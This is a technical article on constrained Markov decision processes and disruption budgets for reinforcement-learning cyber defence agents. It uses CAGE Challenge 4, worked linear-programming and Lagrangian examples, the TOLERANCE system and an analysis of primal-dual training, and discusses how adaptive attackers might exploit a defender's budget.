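# Constrained Markov decision processes and disruption budgets in automated cyber response under adversarial shift

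## The automated response agent, its attacker and its disruption budget

An automated response agent is software that chooses and carries out defensive actions on a computer network without waiting for a person. When monitoring tools raise an alert, the agent can examine the machine involved, end a suspicious process, reinstall the machine or block traffic between parts of the network. Its appeal is that it can act quickly. As Rice, Park and Kwasinski describe in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an intrusion moves across machines in minutes, the security team follows it through alerts that are mostly noise, and every response causes some disruption whether or not the attacker had reached the machine.

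The disruption from a defensive action can rival the damage from an attack. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that defensive actions take place on the same systems they are meant to protect. A patch can take down a company's remote access, and a firewall rule can break a business function. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack that stops the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

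A disruption budget caps how much of this harm the agent may cause. Researchers formulate the task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem in which the agent maximises reward while keeping expected costs under set limits. They usually train the agent by reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

### What the agent receives and what it can do

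CAGE Challenge 4 is a simulated enterprise network with five defending agents. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) describes the 210 numbers that each agent receives at every step. One number gives the phase of a simulated mission, and 32 carry short messages from the other four agents. The rest form three blocks of 59 bits, each describing one subnet (a section of the network). For each of up to 16 machines, a block has one flag for a malicious process and another for a malicious network connection. The remaining 27 bits identify the subnet and record which traffic is blocked or inconsistent with policy. Four of the agents watch one subnet each, and the fifth watches three.

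The agent's direct evidence about any one machine is two yes-or-no flags, which can be wrong or missing. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) modified an earlier simulator in which the defender always observed the attacker's actions. They replaced this perfect detection with rates they considered realistic, including 50% for a new user account, 15% for a new process and 5% for a new session. The defender's performance depended on these rates, and the researchers warn that an agent trained with the wrong ones may fail in a real network.

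The table lists the main actions, with the number of simulator steps that Silva gives for each.

| Action | What it does | Steps | Cost to the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep, Monitor | Waits, or goes on collecting alerts | 1 | None directly, but an intrusion can spread |
| Analyse | Examines one machine more closely | 2 | Little besides time |
| DeployDecoy | Sets up a false target to detect or delay the attacker | 2 | Little besides time |
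| Remove | Ends malicious processes on a machine | 3 | Analyst time for review if the alarm was false |
| Restore | Reinstalls a machine from a clean image | 5 | The machine is offline for its users |
| BlockTrafficZone, AllowTrafficZone | Closes or reopens traffic between zones | 1 | Blocking can cut off legitimate services; either change needs approval and an audit trail |

CAGE Challenge 4 has no action that isolates a single machine, although isolation is common in commercial tools. The nearest equivalent is blocking a zone, which is less precise.

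### The task as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task in which each choice affects later ones. The *state* s is the complete condition of the network at one step, including which machines the attacker controls. The *action* a is what the agent does. The *transition* function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The agent receives a *reward* r after each step, a number that is usually negative in network defence because it counts losses. The *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. An *episode* is one complete run, which lasts 500 steps in CAGE Challenge 4.

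Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Silva uses γ = 0.99, so a loss 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value and a loss 500 steps away for less than 1%. He discounts only the rewards. Disruption costs enter the budget at full weight whenever they occur, since the budget is a rule of governance and a machine that goes offline late in the episode is just as unavailable.

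The agent receives only alerts and flags, not the full state, so a healthy network and a badly infected one can look the same to it. This makes the task a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the policy must choose actions based on observations instead of states.

This definition has no separate term for the attacker. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) explains that the environment is everything other than the defending agent: the machines, the ordinary users and the attacker. The attacker's tactics are therefore part of P. If they change, P changes, and the best policy for the old P may work poorly for the new one.

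### Three limits that a security team would recognise

Silva's budgets cover three kinds of disruption that organisations already manage. Each applies to the whole team of five agents over one episode.

- Downtime: at most 50 Restore actions. Reinstallation takes a machine away from its users, and companies often have agreements about how quickly service must return.
- Responses to false alarms: at most 10. Each one takes analysts' time for review and wears away their trust in the system.
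- Firewall changes: at most 20 actions that block or reopen a zone. In most enterprises such changes need approval.

Five agents that only reinstalled machines could finish about 500 reinstallations in an episode, so the downtime budget allows roughly a tenth of that number. Silva presents the three numbers as test thresholds for the simulator. A real organisation would set its own thresholds based on its service agreements, change-control policy and number of analysts.

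Such a limit is an *episode budget*, which caps the total disruption cost of each episode. The *violation rate* is the share of episodes that exceed this budget. An *average budget* is weaker because it caps only the expected total, so individual episodes can exceed it.

Silva describes a false-alarm response as a Restore or Remove without clear evidence of malice, but his formula counts only Restore. The formula also treats a Restore as justified if any flag is up anywhere in the agent's view, so it does not count reinstalling a healthy machine as a false alarm when a different machine has an alert. An attacker who keeps a single flag raised could therefore stop the false-alarm count from rising at all. The downtime counter does not have this gap because it counts every Restore.

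### Why designers keep the budget apart from the reward

The older practice is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the agent takes a disruptive action. Hicks and colleagues give typical values: −2 when an attacker compromises a machine, −1 for restoring one, and +0.1 for leaving things alone. Suppose the −2 recurs at every step and the attacker would otherwise hold the machine for ten steps. A Restore then saves 20 points if the machine is compromised and loses 1.1 points either way (the penalty plus the forgone +0.1), so restoring raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a compromise is above 5.5%. Few security managers would knowingly approve reinstalling an employee's computer on a 6% suspicion. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) criticise such rewards for drawing "potentially arbitrary numerical equivalences between network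 states and actions".

A fixed penalty per reinstallation also does not limit the total number of reinstallations, which is what the business cares about. An attacker who makes twice as many machines look suspicious can cause roughly twice as many reinstallations. In CAGE Challenge 4, the simulator already deducts one point from the team for every Restore. By Rice and colleagues' accounting, those deductions make up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the challenge's two reference defenders. Yet the agents that Silva trained on reward alone went over the downtime budget in every test episode.

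Bates and colleagues, however, found that defenders trained with very simple rewards, such as +1 for each step on which the attacker held no machine, were more effective than defenders trained with the usual long list of penalties. They did 25 independent training runs for each configuration, in two simulators. The defenders trained with simple rewards could also use costly actions sparingly, even though the rewards did not penalise them. Better reward design may well reduce disruption, but this restraint is a by-product of training and gives a security team no numerical limit to hold the agent to.

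Somebody has to choose the size of a disruption budget too, but this is easier than choosing a reward penalty because people who run networks already think in hours of downtime and firewall changes per week. Almost nobody has an opinion on how many reward points a reinstallation is worth.

### The simulators, and the absence of real deployments

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, often over hundreds of thousands of episodes that each begin from a known starting condition. Companies can't reset a working network that often or let an untrained agent act on it, so agents train in simulators. The most widely used is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. The CAGE challenges use it. They are a public competition series from the Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.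 TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* page dates the first challenge to August 2021.

The second challenge, still popular for experiments with a single agent, has 13 machines in three subnets and 145 possible actions. The third moved to a network of drones. The fourth returned to the enterprise setting, with nine subnets, and DSTG, the Australian defence science agency, lists it as released in February 2024. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how this fourth challenge runs. The attacker starts in a contractor's network and tries to work inwards. Simulated employees work and occasionally fall for a phishing message, which gives the attacker another machine. The rules about which zones may communicate change as the mission moves from planning into its two active phases. The agents lose reward when employees cannot use the services they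 need, whether the attacker or a defender's own block or Restore caused the outage.

The standard attacker follows a fixed table of probabilities and does not learn. For example, once it has full control of a machine but has not yet scanned the surrounding subnet, it keeps exploring with probability 0.5, sabotages the machine's main function with probability 0.25 and degrades its services with probability 0.25. Hicks and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 25 specialists, warn that training against simple or predictable attackers produces brittle defences.

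Rice and colleagues found that the simulator silently discards an order given to an agent whose previous action is still running, but still applies a one-point penalty if the discarded order was a Restore. A count of disruption based on the orders an agent issues may therefore include reinstallations that never took place.

As far as published work shows, learned response agents are not in use on real networks in 2026. Oesch and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such agents were "still not used in practice", and in November 2026 Rice and colleagues still knew of no production defender whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. Companies instead run playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears. The NCSC is building an automated defence called Cyber Shield for government networks and critical infrastructure, but Chismon, in the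 post that Martin covered, judged that defence by AI agents was not ready to be relied on. Nearly all the evidence about learned disruption budgets in network defence therefore comes from simulation.

### An attacker who adapts

The attacker considered here knows that an automated defender exists, can watch how it reacts, and can change tactics in response. Watching is not hard, since an intruder whose connection drops a few minutes after a noisy scan, but survives after a quiet one, learns something about the policy. The attacker cannot change the agent's parameters or its budget, and can influence the agent only through what it encounters. An *adversarial shift* is a difference between training and deployment that an attacker chooses in this way.

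Attackers can now use inexpensive AI tools for this sort of probing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's finding of 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to the agency, the tools search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run at scale. It did not describe attackers deliberately provoking automated defenders, and it noted that the present tools are noisy and so easy to detect. But each extra alert also gives an automated agent another occasion to reinstall something and use up its disruption budget.

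An adaptive attacker could exploit a disruption budget in two ways. It could provoke the agent with easily faked signs of intrusion until the agent's own responses do the damage. Or, if the agent can no longer act once its budget runs out, the attacker could exhaust the budget first and then begin the real intrusion. A test that checks only whether the agent stays within budget would miss the second attack, and would give a perfect score to an agent that never responds to attacks.

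Suppose a policy met its disruption budget in training, its parameters are then frozen, and an attacker picks the environment in which it runs. The question is therefore whether the policy will stay within its budget and still work as a defence.

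## Constrained Markov decision processes: the model and its exact solution

If a designer knows how a network behaves and the network has few enough states, the designer can find the best policy within a disruption budget exactly, without trial and error, by solving a *linear program*, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The standard account is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which covers a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low while maximising throughput.

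### The constrained problem

In a CMDP, each action in each state has a cost c(s, a) besides its reward r(s, a), and there is a limit d on the expected total cost. Write V_r(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and V_c(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then to

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d.

For a response agent, r measures the damage it averts, c is the disruption cost and d is the budget. An organisation that limits both reinstallations and firewall changes has two cost functions and two constraints. The totals are expectations over everything random in an episode, including the attacker's moves, false alarms and the agent's own random choices, so d limits the average disruption cost per episode.

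Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie (2024), in *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials*, use the same model to choose the next patient's treatment in a trial. They prefer constraints to penalties because a designer knows beforehand that a constraint rules out some policies, while the effect of a penalty term on the final policy is harder to foresee.

### The occupancy measure and the linear program

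The expected reward is not linear in the probabilities that make up the policy π. Whether the agent reinstalls a machine at step 10 depends on what it did in the previous nine steps, so the expected reward contains products of those probabilities.

The way round this is to solve for a different set of unknowns. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the expected, discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s:

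ρ(s, a) = E[ Σ_t γ^(t−1) · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Given these counts, the two totals are V_r = Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a) and V_c = Σ c(s, a) ρ(s, a). Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, trace the modern form of this approach to Borkar's work.

Some tables of counts are impossible, because the agent can act in a state only as often as the network arrives there. This gives one *flow constraint* for each state s:

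Σ_a ρ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′)

The left side counts the agent's actions in s. On the right, p₀(s) is the probability that the episode starts in s, and the sum counts later arrivals. The complete linear program is:

- maximise Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a)
- subject to the flow constraint for every state s,
- the budget constraint Σ c(s, a) ρ(s, a) ≤ d,
- and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

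A standard solver returns the best ρ, and dividing each count by the total for its state recovers the policy:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_{a′} ρ(s, a′)

In a state that the policy never visits, the total is zero and any action will do.

This change of variables gives an equivalent problem. As the course notes *Linear programming formulation* set out, every policy has an occupancy measure that satisfies the flow constraints, and every solution of those constraints is the occupancy measure of the policy that the division produces. The first claim holds even for policies that depend on the full history. An agent that observes the full state therefore cannot improve its expected reward or cost by remembering past states and actions.

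Episodes of fixed length fit the same scheme if the state includes the step number. Discounting is then unnecessary, and the designer can weight reward and cost differently at each step. Silva's arrangement, which discounts the reward but counts disruption in full, is still a linear program in this form.

### The alert example

In a small example of the method, an episode has 500 steps. Each step produces a strong alert with probability 0.02, a weak alert with probability 0.08, or no alert. After each step the agent may isolate the machine concerned, which causes 1 unit of disruption, and the budget allows an average of 20 units per episode. Half of the strong alerts are real intrusions, and isolating a machine during a real intrusion prevents 100 units of damage, so isolating after a strong alert prevents 50 units on average. Isolating after a weak alert prevents 5 units on average, and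 isolating with no alert prevents none.

An average episode has 10 strong alerts (500 × 0.02) and 40 weak ones (500 × 0.08). An agent with no disruption limit would isolate after all of them, for a value of 10 × 50 + 40 × 5 = 700 and a disruption cost of 50. Let x be the expected number of isolations after strong alerts and y the expected number after weak ones. With a disruption budget of 20, the linear program is to maximise 50x + 5y subject to x ≤ 10, y ≤ 40, x + y ≤ 20 and x, y ≥ 0.

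Each isolation uses the same amount of budget, so the agent first isolates on all 10 strong alerts, which leaves 10 units for the 40 weak alerts. The solution is x = 10 and y = 10, with a value of 500 + 50 = 550. Dividing each count by the total number of alerts of that type gives the policy. The agent always isolates after a strong alert and isolates after a weak alert with probability 10/40 = 1/4.

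The example can be solved by hand because the agent's actions do not affect the transitions. Strong and weak alerts arrive at the same rates whatever the agent does, so the flow constraints reduce to the two fixed totals of 10 and 40. In a real network, isolating a machine may stop an intruder from reaching five others, and ignoring a weak alert may lead to several strong ones an hour later. The flow constraints then link the states to one another, and finding the solution takes a computer.

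### Why the best policy may need a coin toss

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that takes one definite action in each state. The optimal policy of a CMDP, however, is in general random, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. In the alert example, a policy that reacts in a fixed way to each kind of alert can isolate on neither kind, on strong alerts only, on weak alerts only, or on both. These policies require 0, 10, 40 and 50 units respectively. The best one within the budget isolates on strong alerts only, which gives a value of 500 and leaves half of the budget unused. Choosing at random whether to isolate on a weak alert adds the remaining 50 in value.

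The linear program also shows that an optimal policy needs little randomness. The feasible solutions form a polytope, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner. With n states and K budgets there are n + K constraints, so at most n + K unknowns are positive at a corner. Each state that the policy visits accounts for at least one positive ρ(s, a), which leaves at most K others. An optimal policy therefore needs at most K more actions than a policy with one action per state. With a single budget, the agent has to mix actions in at most one state, and only two actions there.

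The bound holds under fairly mild conditions. Feinberg and Shwartz prove it for discounted problems in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), even with countably many states, provided that some policy satisfies the constraints. For long-run averages, Ross's *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the process settles into a single recurring group of states under every fixed policy. The bound limits the number of states in which the agent randomises, but the agent can randomise many times in the same state. In the alert example, it randomises in one state (a weak alert) but tosses the coin about 40 times per episode.

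An agent can also use the same budget without randomizing. For a single constraint, Ross shows that a round-robin rule is optimal in the long run. Here it would isolate after every fourth weak alert. An agent that knows the current step could isolate on weak alerts during the first 125 steps and ignore them afterwards, since 125 × 0.08 = 10. This policy also has a total disruption of exactly 20 and a total reward of exactly 550. It is as good as the randomized policy within the model, but an attacker who has worked out the rule would start at step 126. Randomizing helps against an observant attacker, and the linear program does not include that benefit.

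The agent can also randomise once per episode. Piunovskiy and Zhang consider total costs that are never negative and show, under further technical conditions, that an optimal solution with J constraints can be a mixture of at most J + 1 policies that each fix one action per state. In the alert example, the agent could choose at the start of each episode to isolate only on strong alerts, with probability ¾, or on every alert, with probability ¼. The expected cost is ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 50 = 20, and the value is again 550. But about a quarter of the episodes would have about 50 isolations, and few security managers would accept that as keeping to a budget of 20.

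### The Lagrangian and strong duality

The budget can also enter the problem as a price. The *Lagrangian* combines reward and cost into one number,

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d),

where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ ≥ 0 is the price, in units of reward, of one unit of disruption. For a given λ, finding the best policy is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc and no constraint. The best value at that price, as a function of λ, is the *dual function*:

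D(λ) = max_π L(π, λ)

D(λ) is an upper bound on the optimum V\* for every λ ≥ 0. A policy that stays within the budget has V_c(π) ≤ d, so the term −λ(V_c(π) − d) is zero or positive and L is at least V_r. D(λ) is the maximum of L over a set of policies that includes all of these, so it is at least V\*. The lowest of these bounds is min D(λ), and the difference between it and V\* is the *duality gap*.

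In a CMDP the gap is zero, a property called *strong duality*, and it follows from the linear program. Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, with one unknown for each constraint of the original. Here the dual has an unknown v(s) for each flow constraint and the unknown λ ≥ 0 for the budget:

- minimise Σ_s p₀(s) v(s) + λd
- subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state and action.

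For a fixed λ, the smallest v that satisfies these inequalities is the best expected total from each state in the ordinary process with reward r − λc. The minimum over v is therefore D(λ), and minimising over λ as well gives the dual's optimal value, min D(λ). A linear program with a finite optimum has the same optimal value as its dual, so V\* = min D(λ).

The alert example confirms this. At price λ, isolating after a strong alert is worth 50 − λ and after a weak one 5 − λ, and the agent isolates whenever the result is positive. With (z)+ standing for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise, the dual function is

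D(λ) = 10(50 − λ)+ + 40(5 − λ)+ + 20λ.

D(λ) starts at D(0) = 700, the value without the budget constraint. It falls by 30 for each unit of λ until λ = 5, then rises by 10 per unit until λ = 50. The minimum is D(5) = 450 + 0 + 100 = 550, which equals the value from the linear program.

Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proves the same equality for total costs and countably many states, with no duality gap under suitable conditions. When an agent runs indefinitely and its objective is a long-run average, some frequencies may satisfy the flow constraints even though no stationary policy produces them. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) shows that stationary policies do produce the frequencies at every corner of the feasible set, and a linear objective has an optimum at a corner. Strong duality therefore holds for processes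 in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that the process eventually leaves for good. All of these results assume one known set of transition probabilities, and duality can fail when the policy must work in several possible environments.

### Reading the multiplier

At the optimum, price and budget are tied together by *complementary slackness*:

λ\*(V_c(π\*) − d) = 0

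Either the agent uses the whole budget or the price of disruption is zero. *LOLLA* (2026), which treats the choice of transmission rates in mobile networks as a CMDP with a limit on errors, derives this condition from Altman's theorems. In the alert example, the agent uses all 20 units and the price is 5. If the budget were 60, the agent would isolate on every alert and use only 50 units, so the price would be zero.

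*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the optimal multiplier λ\* as a *shadow price*, the rate at which the optimal value improves as the constraint relaxes. With a budget of 21 units instead of 20, the agent in the example could isolate on one more weak alert and gain 5, which equals λ\*. The table gives the solution for other budgets.

| Budget | Isolations after strong alerts | Isolations after weak alerts | Value | Optimal multiplier |
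|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 250 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 500 | anything from 5 to 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 550 | 5 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 600 | 5 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 700 | anything from 0 to 5 |
| 60 | 10 | 40 | 700 | 0 |

Each of the first ten units of budget prevents 50 units of damage, each of the next forty prevents 5, and any beyond that prevent none. A security team could use a table of these values to set the budget. If the managers think taking an employee's computer offline does more than 5 units of damage, they should not raise the limit above 10.

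The table also shows that the multiplier alone does not determine the policy, since budgets of 20 and 30 both give λ = 5. At that value, the benefit of isolating after a weak alert exactly equals the penalty, so the Lagrangian is the same whether the agent isolates on none of the weak alerts, a quarter of them or all of them. Only the budget determines the fraction, which is a quarter for a budget of 20. At λ = 4.99, the best response is to isolate on every weak alert, at a cost of 50, and at λ = 5.01 it is to ignore them all, at a cost of 10. This jump causes no problem for a linear-programming solver, but it does for algorithms that search for λ by gradient steps.

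Strong duality in the finite case needs only one policy that meets the budget. Most papers assume the stronger *Slater condition*, under which some policy stays below the budget by a margin ξ > 0. The margin puts a ceiling on the multiplier. If a policy π̃ costs at most d − ξ, then V\* = D(λ\*) ≥ V_r(π̃) + λ\*ξ, and hence

λ\* ≤ (V\* − V_r(π̃)) / ξ.

In the alert example, an agent that never isolates has cost 0 and value 0, so ξ = 20 and the ceiling is 550/20 = 27.5, well above the true multiplier of 5. An agent whose only costs come from its own disruptive actions always satisfies the Slater condition, because it can always choose to do nothing. *LOLLA* makes the same argument for its radio link, where the most cautious transmission setting always keeps errors below the limit. A constraint on something the attacker also affects, such as the share of time a service is available, may not satisfy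 the condition.

An upper bound on the multiplier also limits how much value a larger budget can add. Raising the budget d by Δ raises D(λ\*) by λ\*Δ, and D is an upper bound on the achievable value, so the gain is at most λ\*Δ. In the example, going from 20 to 60 units gains 150, below the bound of 5 × 40 = 200.

### Hidden states and large networks

The linear program has one unknown for every state-action pair, and the number of pairs grows quickly. In CAGE Challenge 4, each agent receives 177 bits of subnet information, which can take about 2 × 10⁵³ different values, so the program would be too large for any solver.

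The exact method also assumes that the agent knows the true state. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, get round this by treating the last few observations and actions as if they were the state. Their method relies on old observations losing their influence, so that the difference between two beliefs about the network shrinks by at least a factor 1 − κ with each new action and observation. With a window of l steps, the error in any policy's expected reward or cost is then at most

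δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

when reward and cost per step lie between 0 and 1. The researchers then subtract δ(l) from the budget before solving the approximate problem. Any policy that meets the reduced budget in the approximate model also meets the true budget in the real one. The ceiling on the multiplier limits how much reward this caution gives up.

The guarantee takes a great deal of computation at realistic discounts. If γ = 0.99, so that the largest possible total cost is 100, and κ = 0.1, bringing the error below one unit takes a window of 94 steps. With only ten possible combinations of action and observation at each step, there would be about 10⁹⁴ windows. The bound is a worst case, and a much shorter window may do well in practice, but a designer could not use the formula to prove it. For all but small networks, researchers instead learn an approximate solution by gradient steps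 on the policy and the multiplier.

### TOLERANCE: a security system solved exactly

Some security decision problems are small enough to solve exactly. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) presents TOLERANCE, a system for services that run as identical copies, or replicas, on several machines. The replicas use a voting protocol to agree on each answer, and the service stays correct as long as no more than f machines are compromised or out of action at once. Adding replicas makes the service safer but costs more to run.

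A central controller decides how many replicas there should be. Its state s is the expected number of healthy machines, and at each step it adds one machine or none. It minimizes the average number of machines, subject to at least f + 1 of them being healthy for at least a share ε of the time. This is mathematically the same kind of problem as that of a response agent under a disruption budget, but the roles are reversed, with continuity of service as the constraint and expense as the objective.

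Since the service runs indefinitely, Hammar and Stadler use long-run averages. The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) becomes the share of time that the controller spends in state s taking action a, so the shares add up to one and the flow constraints lose their starting term and their discount. The program is:

- minimise Σ s · ρ(s, a)
- subject to Σ ρ(s, a) = 1,
- Σ_a ρ(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′) for every s,
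- the sum of ρ(s, a) over all states with s ≥ f + 1 being at least ε,
- and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

Their experiments use at most 13 machines, which gives 14 states. With 2 actions in each state, there are only 28 unknowns. Their solver took under two minutes for systems of up to 2,048 machines.

Under conditions that Hammar and Stadler consider mild, some optimal policy is a random mixture of two threshold rules, each of which adds a machine when the number of healthy machines falls to or below a certain level. Having two rules is consistent with the general theory for a single constraint. The linear program gives the optimum even without these conditions.

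This CMDP does not cover when to restore a compromised replica. A separate controller on each machine uses intrusion alerts to estimate the probability that its replica is compromised, and replaces the replica with a fresh one when that probability passes a threshold. This problem is far harder to solve exactly because the true state is hidden, so the researchers searched for good thresholds numerically. The number of restorations has no budget. Instead, the objective includes a penalty for restorations that is weighed against slow recovery, much like the reward penalties in the CAGE challenges.

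Hammar and Stadler tested the whole TOLERANCE system on 13 physical servers with ten types of intrusion, from guessing weak passwords to exploiting known software flaws. They ran each configuration with 20 random seeds. With TOLERANCE, the service was available 99% to 100% of the time, whether it started with three, six or nine machines. Without any recovery, it was available 8% to 17% of the time. The usual practice of restoring every replica on a fixed schedule, starting with three machines, gave 97% availability with a 15-minute schedule and 93% with a 25-minute one. TOLERANCE began recovery about a minute and a half after a compromise, compared with six to nine minutes for these schedules. It also restored replicas more often, in 9% of time steps compared with 6.5% and 4%.

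The experiment is good evidence for fast, alert-driven recovery but weaker evidence for the CMDP. Measured availability was far above the required 90%. By complementary slackness, a constraint with slack has a Lagrange multiplier of zero, which suggests that quick restoration kept the service up and the controller seldom needed to add machines to maintain availability. Hammar and Stadler found that adjusting the number of replicas helps mainly when machines crash often.

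The attacker's behaviour is fixed in the model. In the experiments, each healthy machine had a 10% chance of being compromised per one-minute step, independently of the other machines and of anything the controllers did. The researchers justify the independence between machines by noting that they run different software in different locations. The alerts also followed fixed distributions, which the researchers estimated from 25,000 samples, and they obtained the transition probabilities in the linear program by simulating recovery against this same attacker. An intruder who attacked several machines together, or waited for a restoration to finish before striking, would change those probabilities, and the solver's answer would be optimal only for the old ones.

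Hammar and Stadler acknowledge one such attack, in which an intruder could send a flood of false alerts to trigger needless restorations. They write that analysing this requires game theory, with an attacker who exploits the defender's strategy. Later the same year, in his doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) modelled TOLERANCE as a game on both levels, in which the attacker also chooses a strategy.

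## Training with a Lagrange multiplier

When a network is too large for linear programming, researchers train the policy by trial and error and adjust λ, the penalty per unit of disruption, as they go. The standard method is a *primal-dual* loop, which alternates between improving the policy (the primal variable) at the current λ and correcting λ (the dual variable) according to how much disruption the policy caused. The loop needs a simulator in which the agent can run episodes, but not a table of transition probabilities.

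### The primal-dual loop

Each pass through the loop has four steps.

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy, and record the reward and the disruption cost at every step.
2. Estimate two *advantages* for each action. The reward advantage A_r(s, a) is the extra total reward from taking action a in state s, compared with the policy's average result in that state. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the same comparison for disruption cost.
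3. Adjust the policy so that actions with a high A_r − λA_c become more likely.
4. Average the total cost per episode over the batch, and set λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d)), where d is the budget and η is a small step size.

If the policy exceeds the disruption budget, the penalty λ on disruption rises for the next pass, and if the policy stays under budget, the penalty falls. The maximum with 0 stops λ from turning negative, which would reward the agent for disruption. Step 4 is also gradient descent on the dual function. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) shows that the slope of that function at λ is the budget minus the disruption caused by the best policy for that λ.

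Most reinforcement learning algorithms can carry out step 3. The usual choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO uses episodes from the current policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It removes the incentive to move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow range around 1, which limits how much a single noisy batch can change the policy.

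Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined PPO with the multiplier update and called the result PPO-Lagrangian. They tested it on 18 simulated robot tasks with a limit of 25 on average cost per episode. At the end of training, its average excess over the limit was 2.6% of that of ordinary PPO, which ignores costs. But it earned only 24% of ordinary PPO's reward, and practically none with the most complex robot, which had four legs.

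### The alert example, pass by pass

In the alert example, the budget is 20 units and the optimal policy isolates after every strong alert and a quarter of the weak ones. Suppose that step 3 finds the exact best policy for the current λ, that the measured cost equals the expected cost, that λ starts at 0 and that η = 0.07. The best policy has a cost of 50 units when λ is below 5 and 10 units when λ is between 5 and 50. The multiplier therefore rises by 0.07 × 30 = 2.1 after a pass with a cost of 50 units and falls by 0.07 × 10 = 0.7 after a pass with a cost of 10 units.

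| Pass | λ | The policy isolates on | Cost | Value | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | all alerts | 50 | 700 | +2.1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | all alerts | 50 | 700 | +2.1 |
| 3 | 4.2 | all alerts | 50 | 700 | +2.1 |
| 4 | 6.3 | strong alerts | 10 | 500 | −0.7 |
| 5 | 5.6 | strong alerts | 10 | 500 | −0.7 |
| 6 | 4.9 | all alerts | 50 | 700 | +2.1 |
| 7 | 7.0 | strong alerts | 10 | 500 | −0.7 |
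| 8 | 6.3 | strong alerts | 10 | 500 | −0.7 |

Pass 8 has the same multiplier as pass 4, so the loop keeps repeating the same four passes. One of the four policies has a cost of 50 units and the other three have a cost of 10 each. Over a full cycle, the average cost and value are exactly 20 and 550. These averages match the solution of the linear program, but no single pass produces the optimal policy.

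A smaller step size brings the multiplier closer to its optimal value of 5, but not the policy to its optimum, because the policy still jumps between 10 and 50 units of disruption when the multiplier crosses 5. With η = 0.007, the multiplier ends up moving between 4.97 and 5.18, but one policy in four still causes 50 units of disruption and the other three cause 10.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this is a general property of the method. They prove that if the agent keeps acting while the updates continue, its long-run average cost meets the budget with probability one. Its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible gap between cost and budget. In the alert example, B is 30, so the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 31.5 points of value, and the actual loss is zero. But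 the theorem covers the whole sequence of policies, and the researchers stress that one cannot stop the loop at some pass and conclude that the current policy is close to optimal.

### Deploying the last checkpoint

Developers normally deploy a *checkpoint*, the policy's parameters saved at the end of training. In the alert example, a developer who stops at an arbitrary pass has a one-in-four chance of deploying a policy whose cost is two and a half times the budget. Otherwise, the policy uses only half the budget and gives up 50 points of value. In both cases, a smoothed training curve would show an average cost of 20, so the policy would appear to meet the budget exactly.

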